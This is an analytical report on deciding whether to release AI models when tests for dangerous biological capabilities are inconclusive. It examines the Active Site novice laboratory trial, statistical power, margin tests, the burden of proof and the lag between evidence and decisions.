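# Deciding When Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities Are Inconclusive

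## The decision and the evidence it rests on

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Some of these tests give a clear answer that the developer can act on, but many do not. A study may find no statistically significant effect without ruling out a harmful one, and the developer may have since replaced the models tested.

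Suppose a company has finished training a language model and plans to release it within weeks. Researchers tested the model's predecessors in a laboratory trial and found no statistically significant difference in task completion between novices who used them and novices who had only the internet. The new model scores higher on written biology tests than the models in the trial, and nobody has repeated the trial with it. The company can release the model as it is, release it with added safeguards, restrict access to customers it has vetted, or wait for a new trial. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them later, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out.

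The example closely follows real events. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial. Stronger models were on the market before the results were published.

### Uplift, thresholds, safeguards and elicitation

Uplift is how much more people can do with a model than they can without it. The comparison is usually with people who have only the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming, so the choice of baseline matters a good deal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks use web search as the baseline, and suggests adding specialised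 textbooks where the worry is about skilled actors. OpenAI instead compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline like this has an advantage because today's internet contains a great deal of AI, so uplift over it can shrink while the absolute danger grows.

Organisations also define "uplift" differently, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses the term for increases in bad actors' ability to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Two reports of "no uplift" may therefore be about different quantities.

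A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will act. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) explains that evaluators can derive one from a risk they consider unacceptable or from what threat actors can already do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons covers systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's corresponding "High" threshold, reproduced in the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Neither phrase contains a number, so when a trial's result is in percentage points, someone has to decide how many are "significant" or "meaningful".

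Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a capable model. They include programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, restrictions on who may use the model, and protection of its weights against theft.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's full ability out of it, through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds. Weak elicitation is harder to identify in human studies. In an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models find out what had gone wrong. This could reflect poor elicitation or simply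 how novices behave, and he would want more data before deciding whether it mattered.

### Three kinds of evidence

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations as measurements on proxy tasks, chosen because performance on them should indicate how close a model is to a threshold. No test observes the catastrophe itself. In biology, developers have relied mainly on benchmarks, expert red-teaming and controlled human trials.

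A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why virology experiments fail and how to fix them. It measures how well a model answers these questions, but not what a person could do with the answers. According to METR, the test cost roughly $0.4 million to build, and LAB-Bench, another set of biology tasks, cost $2.9 million. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it on every new model in the short time before a release.

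In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge its quality. Anthropic had biology experts use Mythos, a restricted-access model, to draw up a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Red-teaming mainly requires the time of a few scarce specialists, so it takes roughly days or weeks. A workable dangerous answer is strong evidence that the capability exists, but failure to find one may only mean that the experts ran out of time or ideas. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices, who would not recognise a bad answer.

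A controlled human trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning participants to work with or without a model and comparing how many succeed. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and ran for eight weeks. Including preparation, the project took a team of four more than a year. In cheaper trials, participants give written answers instead of doing laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an early example, in which OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain from GPT-4.

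The difference in cost between benchmarks and trials is smaller than it looks, because models overtake most biology benchmarks within months, according to METR, and somebody has to keep paying for new ones. Time is the harder constraint. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and a rigorous trial takes many weeks even when the team and the laboratory are ready. A trial also measures the model and its users together, so it will have understated what the model makes possible if people get better at using AI over the following months or if outside programmers build tools around the model.

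### Reading a trial's result

The rest of this report repeatedly uses four statistical terms, which one example can illustrate. A commuter suspects that a new route to work is faster than her old one. She times ten journeys on each and finds the new route three minutes faster on average.

By convention, her difference is statistically significant if two equally fast routes would produce a gap at least that large by chance less than one time in twenty. With journey times that vary by about five minutes from day to day (the standard deviation), a three-minute difference is not significant. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit her data reasonably well, here from about two minutes slower to eight minutes faster. Power is the probability that her twenty journeys would give a significant result if the new route really saved a certain amount of time. For a saving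 of five minutes, it is only slightly above one half. Pre-registration means that she writes down what she will compare and how before the first journey, so that she cannot drop the rainy days after seeing the results.

Her result is null, meaning she found no statistically significant difference. It does not show that the routes are equally fast, because her data are also consistent with a saving of eight minutes. To rule out a saving of five minutes or more, she would need a confidence interval that lies entirely below five minutes.

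### Why biology benchmarks stopped giving a clear answer

Until about 2025, developers could often do without trials. A model that knew less than a specialist about why experiments fail could hardly replace the specialist a novice lacks, so a score below the experts' supported a clear "no". Since nobody can test constantly, developers also built in some warning time by setting safety buffers, which are pass conditions meant to show that a model is still some months, or some amount of computing power, away from the threshold.

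Models then began to outscore the experts. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. In the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1%. By the spring of 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. SecureBio has also produced a test on human pathogens, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 48.3% to 61% on it for the models it compares. The expert baseline on that test is 31%, though the experts answered only questions from their own fields, while the models answered the whole set.

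Models passed human baselines on some tests before others. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that all of OpenAI's models scored above the human average of 40% on a set of virology questions, but below the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. For a while, a developer could therefore still cite a task that models did worse than specialists, but a safety argument that depends on the last such benchmark will not hold for long.

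A score above the experts' does not prove danger either. A model almost has to know more than a specialist on paper to replace one, but that knowledge is far from sufficient. Benchmarks leave out manual skill and the know-how that people acquire only by practice, and they do not test whether a novice can get the expert answer out of the model. Novices struggle with this even on written tests. Those who took the Virology Capabilities Test with the help of language models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone, although some of the difference may be because the novices used older models. OpenAI evidently did not take o3's result as proof, since its internal safety group reviewed the evaluations and concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology.

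Other evidence is mixed and has not settled the question. One 2026 study reviewed by Chan and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet on biological tasks at a computer, while the Active Site trial found no significant effect on laboratory work. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the tasks are so different. The laboratory result is also becoming dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the models in the trial gave wrong advice on points that 2026 models get right.

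Anthropic (2026) describes the resulting position as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. OpenAI was later in a similar position, announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

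### Two errors and the burden of proof

The developer decides whether to restrict the model, through safeguards, limited access or delay, without knowing whether the model gives dangerous uplift. Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the model gives dangerous uplift and whether the developer restricts it.

| | Developer restricts the model | Developer releases it without restriction |
|---|---|---|
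| **The model gives dangerous uplift** | Justified restriction | False reassurance |
| **The model does not** | Over-restriction | Justified release |

False reassurance means deciding that a model is safe enough when it is not. Over-restriction means imposing safeguards or delay on a model that did not need them. A standard significance test limits the probability of finding an effect that does not exist, which leads to over-restriction. The probability of missing a real effect, which leads to false reassurance, depends on the study's power and therefore on the number of participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance threshold for novel causal claims, one in 200 instead of one in 20. This is sensible protection against false discoveries, but with the same number of participants it makes missing a danger more likely.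 The paper also recommends reporting the size of the effect with its confidence interval, which is more useful to a developer than "not significant" alone.

When a test result is inconclusive, the developer's decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule of "restrict unless ruled out", the developer must show that uplift is below a stated level before releasing the model freely. Under "release unless shown", the burden falls on whoever wants the restriction, such as a regulator, an outside critic or the company's own safety team. Suppose a company considers a rise of ten percentage points in novices' success rate dangerous, and a trial's confidence interval runs from five points worse to fifteen points better. With the same data, the company would restrict the model under the first rule and release it under the second.

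The rule also affects which studies people will pay for. If the developer must rule out danger, a small, imprecise trial is of little use to it, so it has a reason to fund a larger one. If others must show the danger, an imprecise trial helps the developer because such a trial will probably find no statistically significant effect.

Writers on safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer justifies that a system is safe enough, generally put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires anyone who argues that a model is too weak to do harm to show that it falls short by a wide margin, because later improvements in the tools around a model can add to its abilities. Once testing has confirmed meaningful uplift, the developer can no longer make that argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) develops the alternative argument that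 the developer's safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A model in the zone of ambiguity fits neither case neatly, because its developer cannot show that it is too weak to do harm and nobody has confirmed uplift.

Company policies are less uniform. Anthropic recommends that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. This places the burden on developers, but it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unconditionally on its own. OpenAI commits not to deploy models that reach its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The effect of that commitment depends on whether "reach" covers a model about which the company is unsure. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026)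 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in an essay that developers agree on a common capability limit and not exceed it until they can monitor their models' behaviour better. The proposal binds no one so far.

A developer with a finished model and an old null result has a few weeks to decide. Governments face the same difficulty over a longer period. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that may be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

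## What a trial without significant uplift can rule out

A developer that bears the burden of proof will look first to the Active Site trial, the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. Its data rule out a very large effect, but the models could still have doubled novices' success rate.

### How Active Site set up the trial

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

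Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

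The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute without that safeguard. For the internet group, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, although four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

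Before participants started work, Active Site registered completion of all three core tasks as its primary endpoint, the outcome on which the main conclusion would depend. It required all three because a person who fails any one of them does not end up with a virus.

### What the trial found

Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The table gives this result and the success rates for each task, from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A ratio above one means the model group did better.

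| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks (primary endpoint)** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
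| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (p = 0.059). The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The exception was cloning, where the models often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences and recommending specific materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, so the internet group also had a strong source of help.

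The model group also got further through the tasks, even where it did not finish more of them. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (Active Site counts 17 steps in its own summary, with the model group ahead on 16.) The steps build on each other, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Somebody who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few capable people in one group can put it ahead at every step. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this by using the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

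After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which combines the data with an initial assumption about which effects are plausible. If the model and that assumption are right, its 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The researchers estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the rate of completing all three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site uses the second interval when it tells the public that uplift for the average novice probably lies between 0.69 and 2.4.

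The upper limit of 2.62 occurs twice by coincidence, so the agreement does not make either figure more reliable. On the primary endpoint, it is a limit on how much models raised the rate of completing all three core tasks, and it is based on nine successes. In the Bayesian analysis, it is a limit on how much they would raise success on one further task of a similar kind, and it is based on the results of all five tasks. A limit for a single task does not apply to the whole process. For example, if models raised success on each of three independent tasks by a factor of 1.42, they would raise the rate of completing all three by a factor of almost three. The estimate for the core tasks together is much lower, probably because the tasks in the trial were not independent and the models gave no visible help with finishing the cloning task.

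### Why the trial had so little power

Active Site planned its trial for 90% power. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. Only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks.

Most of the error came from two tasks. The planners expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Their assumption of 53% for cell culture was close to the actual 55%. The primary endpoint required success at all three core tasks, so the two overestimates were enough to make its calculation wrong.

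When success rates are low, the precision of a comparison between two groups depends mostly on the number of successes and hardly at all on the number of participants. The trial had 153 participants but only nine successes, so its estimate was imprecise. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If six people in the model group had succeeded instead of four, the upper limit of the interval would have risen from 2.62 to about 3.5.

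The researchers recalculated the trial's power using the 6.6% success rate they observed in the internet group. If language models had doubled novices' odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, so it would have missed it almost two times in three. If they had tripled the odds, the chance of detection would have been 73%. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so doubling them would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

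The result was still informative. According to METR (2026), it surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several of them lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. They had some reason to, because the trial makes an effect as large as its planners expected very unlikely, at least in percentage points. The planners expected a difference of almost 22 points, and the 95% interval runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group. As a ratio, however, their assumption is a factor of 2.15, which lies inside the interval for the ratio, so whether the trial refuted their expectation depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio.

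### Testing whether uplift is below a margin

A standard trial tests whether its data are compatible with no effect. Ruling out a danger requires testing whether the data are compatible with an effect large enough to be dangerous. Medical researchers use this approach in non-inferiority tests, which aim to show that a cheaper or safer drug is not meaningfully less effective than an established one. An equivalence test checks both directions, to show that one drug is neither much worse nor much better than another. For uplift, only the upper side matters, because a model that makes novices less successful poses no danger of this kind.

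The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter for the decision. She then treats "uplift is at least as large as the margin" as the hypothesis to reject, so that she presumes danger until she has evidence against it. To test this hypothesis, she compares the upper limit of the confidence interval with the margin. If the limit is below the margin, she can rule out uplift of that size or larger at the chosen level of confidence. If the limit is above the margin, she can't rule it out, even if the standard test found no significant uplift.

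The level of confidence depends on the interval she uses. With a 95% interval, if the true uplift were as large as the margin, the trial would still pass the test by chance one time in forty, because half of the remaining 5% lies at the other end of the interval. If she can accept one time in twenty, she can use a 90% interval, which is narrower.

For the Active Site trial, a margin of five is a useful starting point. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The upper limit on the primary endpoint is 2.62, so the trial rules out a fivefold uplift for the models and novices it tested. It does not rule out a twofold uplift. The upper limit of the 90% interval, recalculated with the researchers'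 method, is about 2.2, which is also above two.

The standard test and the margin test can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a larger trial found an interval from 1.1 to 1.6. The uplift would be statistically significant, but a developer with a margin of two could still release the model because the trial would have ruled out a doubling. The Active Site trial found no significant uplift but did not rule out a doubling. A headline that reported only significance would make the Active Site result sound more reassuring than the larger trial's.

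#### Ratios and percentage points

A margin can be set as a ratio or in percentage points, and the choice can decide the outcome. On the primary endpoint, the upper limit for the difference is 6.9 percentage points, so the trial rules out a rise of ten points. It does not rule out a doubling, which is a rise of only 6.6 points from the base rate of 6.6%. On this evidence, a company would therefore consider the model safe if its margin were ten points, but not if its margin were a doubling.

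A margin in percentage points is too easy to meet when the outcome is rare. If a model raises the share of novices who can do something dangerous from one in a hundred to nine in a hundred, there are nine times as many capable novices, but the rise is only eight points. Ratios are a poor choice for common outcomes. In cell culture, a doubling was impossible because twice the internet group's 55.3% is more than 100%, so it means little that the interval for the ratio ends at 1.62 and excludes one. In percentage points, the interval extends to 28 points in favour of the model group, so a considerable gain remains possible.

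The odds ratio works at both low and high success rates, because odds have no upper limit. For cell culture, the counts give an odds ratio of about 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.5. Few people have an intuition for odds, so a developer that sets a margin as an odds ratio should also give the corresponding success rates.

#### Careless conduct makes it easier to rule out uplift

In a standard trial, researchers hoping to find an effect have good reason to run the study well, because sloppiness tends to hide the effect. In a margin test, sloppiness tends to help a developer who wants reassurance, because anything that makes the two groups more alike brings the result closer to "no uplift". This happens if members of the internet group secretly use chatbots, if members of the model group barely use theirs, or if many people in both groups drop out.

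The Active Site trial had limited problems with adherence and attendance. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion. Some members of the model group hardly used the models. Another 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. For cell culture, the model group's advantage was 13.6 percentage points among all participants and 17.2 points among those who attended regularly. The larger figure was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it compares only the people who stayed, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike at the start. A developer relying on a margin test should therefore meet its margin in both analyses.

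#### Whom the limit covers

An upper limit on uplift applies to the average participant under the conditions of the trial. If a model helped a few novices a great deal and most very little, the average would hardly move. The researchers looked for groups that benefited more, by biology experience, previous use of language models and reasoning ability, and found none. They could check only cell culture, where there were enough successes. A trial too small to measure an average effect precisely also has even less chance of finding differences between subgroups.

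The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project, and the cloning task was simpler than cloning usually is. Success was harder in other ways, because participants had at most 156 hours, could not study in the evenings and could not email someone who knew more. How these differences affect uplift is hard to predict, since a model might help more with planning a whole project than with any one of its steps. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. METR adds that the trial addresses only one kind of threat, a novice who wants to do laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run.

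### How many participants it takes to exclude a doubling

The Active Site trial gives planners of later trials a realistic base rate, which they previously had to guess. With it, one can calculate how many people a trial would need to exclude a given uplift. For ratios, the usual approximation is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] / (ln M − ln R)²

Here n is the number of participants in each group, p₀ is the success rate with the internet alone and p₁ is the success rate with the model. M is the margin and R is the true uplift, both as ratios, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 5% and 1.282 to a power of 90%, meaning a 90% probability that the trial excludes the margin.

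Suppose the model truly gives no uplift, so both success rates are 6.6% and R is one. For a margin of two, the second factor is 28.3 and the denominator is 0.48, which gives about 505 participants per group. The total is just over 1,000, between six and seven times as many as Active Site recruited. The table shows the same calculation for other margins.

| Margin | Success rate it implies, from a base of 6.6% | Participants needed per group | Did the Active Site trial exclude it? |
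|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 33% | about 95 | Yes |
| Threefold | 20% | about 200 | Yes |
| Twofold | 13% | about 505 | No |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | about 1,475 | No |

Active Site was able to exclude a threefold uplift with fewer than half the participants the table calls for only because the model group happened to have one fewer success than the internet group. With its size and base rate, the trial had about a 30% chance of excluding a doubling even if the models gave no help. Failure to exclude a doubling is therefore very weak evidence that the models doubled the success rate.

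The requirement of 505 people per group rises to about 620 with the stricter error rate of one in forty, and falls to about 365 if a power of 80% is enough. The most important assumption behind it is that the model gives no uplift. If the true ratio is instead 1.42, the Bayesian estimate for a typical task, a trial would need about 1,740 people per group to distinguish it from a margin of two. A developer whose model gives modest but tolerable uplift would therefore have great difficulty proving with this endpoint that the uplift is below the margin. The approximation is also rough when successes are few, so a planner should check the numbers by simulation.

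Nobody has run a laboratory trial of this size. METR considers money a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, and notes that most of the costs are fixed. But a trial in which more than 1,000 novices each spend eight weeks in a laboratory would also need many more benches and staff. Making the endpoint more informative is more realistic than recruiting six times as many people.

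### What better endpoints gain and what they cost

A trial is much more informative when about half of the participants achieve the outcome than when hardly any do. To exclude a doubling of the odds, a trial needs roughly 580 people per group if the base rate is 6.6%, but only about 145 if it is 50%. Planners can raise a low base rate toward 50% by making the task easier, giving participants more time or counting partial success.

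Active Site preregistered one measure of partial success, a milestone for each task. More of the model group than the internet group reached the milestone in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%), while in virus production 13% of each group did. None of these differences is significant either. The milestones came late in each task, so they could not distinguish participants who had made good progress from those who had barely started.

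A scale that records the furthest step each person reached uses more of the information, because even participants who failed contribute to it. The researchers' analysis of these steps assumes that language models multiply the odds of getting further by the same factor at every step of a task. In cloning, however, the model group was ahead until the last step and then fell behind. The final difference was only two people and may be due to chance. If it was not, models can help novices start a job that they still cannot finish, and measuring progress would overstate the danger. Counting only the people who finish could also understate it, because those who get further in eight weeks may be the ones who would succeed in sixteen.

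Pooling several tasks also adds information. It reduced the upper limit for the core tasks from 2.62 to 2.35, which still does not exclude a doubling. Pooling also requires assuming that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. Tasks at which many people succeed, such as cell culture, supply most of the information, but they are not the ones that stopped participants from completing the workflow.

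All of these gains are much less useful if researchers choose the endpoint after seeing the data. From the Active Site trial, a developer looking for reassurance could correctly report that a doubling was excluded for cloning, where the upper limit is 1.69, while a critic could correctly report that even a threefold uplift remains possible for virus production.

The same freedom produces false alarms. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Active Site's researchers compared success rates, milestones, completion times and numbers of attempts across several tasks. One significant result was that the model group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier (p = 0.02). The researchers did not correct the secondary results for the number of comparisons, arguing that each task measures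 a distinct skill. This is defensible if missing a danger is the greater worry, but one significant result among many then deserves only moderate weight. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists analysis choices that researchers did not specify beforehand as a threat to a trial's conclusions.

The next trial can avoid most of these problems. Active Site has published its definitions of the steps, so other researchers could register a progress score as their primary endpoint and set a margin for it before they begin. They would still have to explain why a given amount of extra progress is dangerous, which is harder than explaining why completing a virus is dangerous.

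### Earlier null results

Several earlier studies also found no significant uplift, but none of them could have ruled out a moderate effect. Commentators have nonetheless cited them as evidence that language models add little to biological risk.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams played attackers and drew up plans on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. OpenAI's written trial of GPT-4, published the same year, covered the stages of making a biological threat. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a practical trial, for which OpenAI provided the models, and had employees without laboratory experience carry out a standard genetic engineering exercise with bacteria.

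| Study | Participants | Models | Result | What it could exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (2024) | 15 small teams | Two publicly available models | No significant difference in the quality of plans (reported p = 0.64) | Only enormous effects |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, not significant | Large effects on written answers |
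| Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) | 10 employees | OpenAI's o1 | No significant difference | Practically nothing |

The last column follows from the sample sizes. Mouton and colleagues assigned each of four scenarios to one team with only the internet and to one team with each of the two models, which makes four teams per condition. The other three teams had a different make-up. With so few teams, a 95% interval extends more than one and a half standard deviations to either side of the observed difference, so the study can exclude only effects that would be obvious without statistics. RAND, which published the study, summarised it by saying that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". That is accurate, but with 15 teams only a huge change would have been measurable. Some of the teams also struggled with models that refused to answer, so the study partly tested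 the models' refusals instead of their knowledge.

If OpenAI divided each of its two groups evenly, it compared 25 people with 25, and the interval extends a little more than half a standard deviation to either side. That is much better, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect, and the observed differences were all in the direction of uplift. The Los Alamos study had five people per group, so a significant result would have required a difference as large as four successes with the model and none without it. Its researchers presented it as a pilot, and it was useful for what it taught them about running such studies.

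Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to a statistical correction in OpenAI's analysis because it changed which results counted as statistically significant. OpenAI had compared the groups on several outcomes, and the correction requires stronger evidence for each comparison the more comparisons there are. Like a stricter significance threshold, such a correction makes it easier to miss a real effect, and that risk was already high with groups this small. Reporting an upper limit on uplift for each outcome and comparing it with a margin would have shown readers how much uplift the study left open. Walsh's more basic objection to both 2024 studies is that they tested whether people could find and use information, not whether they could make anything with it.

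## How far models move while a trial runs

A trial large enough to rule out a doubling of novices' success would rule it out only for the models its participants used. Developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results are public. The evidence lag is the time from the start of a study to when its result can inform a decision.

### Where the time goes

Before a trial starts, researchers have to design the tasks, try them out, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. After it ends, they have to analyse the data and publish. The stages of the Active Site trial were roughly as follows.

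| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design, piloting, ethics approval and recruitment | Before 26 June 2025 | Probably four months or more |
| Laboratory sessions | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | Eight weeks |
| Analysis, review and publication | 22 August 2025 to 18 February 2026 | Almost six months |

The preparation time is an inference from METR's statement that the whole project took more than a year. If that year ended with publication, the preparations took at least four months.

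The answer becomes out of date in the months after the laboratory opens. Preparation before then only delays the answer to a new question, because the researchers can choose the models on opening day. Laboratory work took up only about a quarter of the time between the first session and publication. In the remaining months, Active Site analysed the data, the Forecasting Research Institute collected experts' predictions of the result, and an advisory board considered whether publishing was ethically safe.

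Later trials could shorten this last stage. Active Site wrote its analysis plan and code before it knew who had been in which group, and its primary endpoint needed only one comparison. A team that works this way could tell developers and governments the main result within weeks of the last session and publish the rest later. But developers and governments might then act on an incomplete picture. In this trial, the primary endpoint showed less sign of uplift than most of the secondary results.

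A larger trial would make the lag worse. Ruling out a doubling would take about 1,000 participants, and Active Site's laboratory handled about 150 per round, split between morning and afternoon sessions. Testing everyone there would take seven consecutive eight-week rounds, or more than a year, and the models would change between rounds. Using several laboratories in parallel would avoid the delay.

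### New models in the middle of a trial

METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. The model group started with models including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that Active Site added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, which were days 28 and 35 of 39. Participants could therefore use GPT-5 for at most 12 days and Opus 4.1 for at most five.

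Both groups worked through the same weeks, so the additions do not bias the comparison between them. But they mean that the trial measured the uplift from access to whatever models three companies offered during one summer. This is realistic, since a novice with bad intentions would also switch to a better model when one appeared. However, a developer has to decide about one model, and the result can't be attributed to any single model.

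Researchers cannot isolate GPT-5's effect by comparing work before and after 7 August, because by then participants had six weeks of practice. OpenAI therefore could not cite the trial's upper limit on uplift as a limit for GPT-5, even though some participants had access to the model. Keeping the list of models fixed would have given a clearer result for older models. Assigning each participant to a single model would have answered the developer's question, but it would have divided the very few successes among even smaller groups.

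### Converting months into capability

About 7.8 months (237 days) passed between the first session and publication. One measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the best models at publication could complete tasks nearly four times as long as the best models at the start. At the same rate, the time horizon would be about 16 times its starting length by November 2026. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the doubling time is seven months, the time horizon only slightly more than doubled by publication.

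Scores on biology tests have risen more slowly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models in spring 2026 answered 25% to 40% more questions correctly than the best model had a year earlier.

Neither measure can be converted directly into laboratory uplift. Time horizons come mainly from software tasks that models do on their own, whereas the trial measured how well novices did lab work with a model's advice. Written biology tests are closer to the subject, but o3 already outscored most virologists on them when the trial began, and the model group still had no significant advantage. Researchers would need at least one more trial, with newer models, to find out how much uplift rises with each doubling of the time horizon or each ten points on a test.

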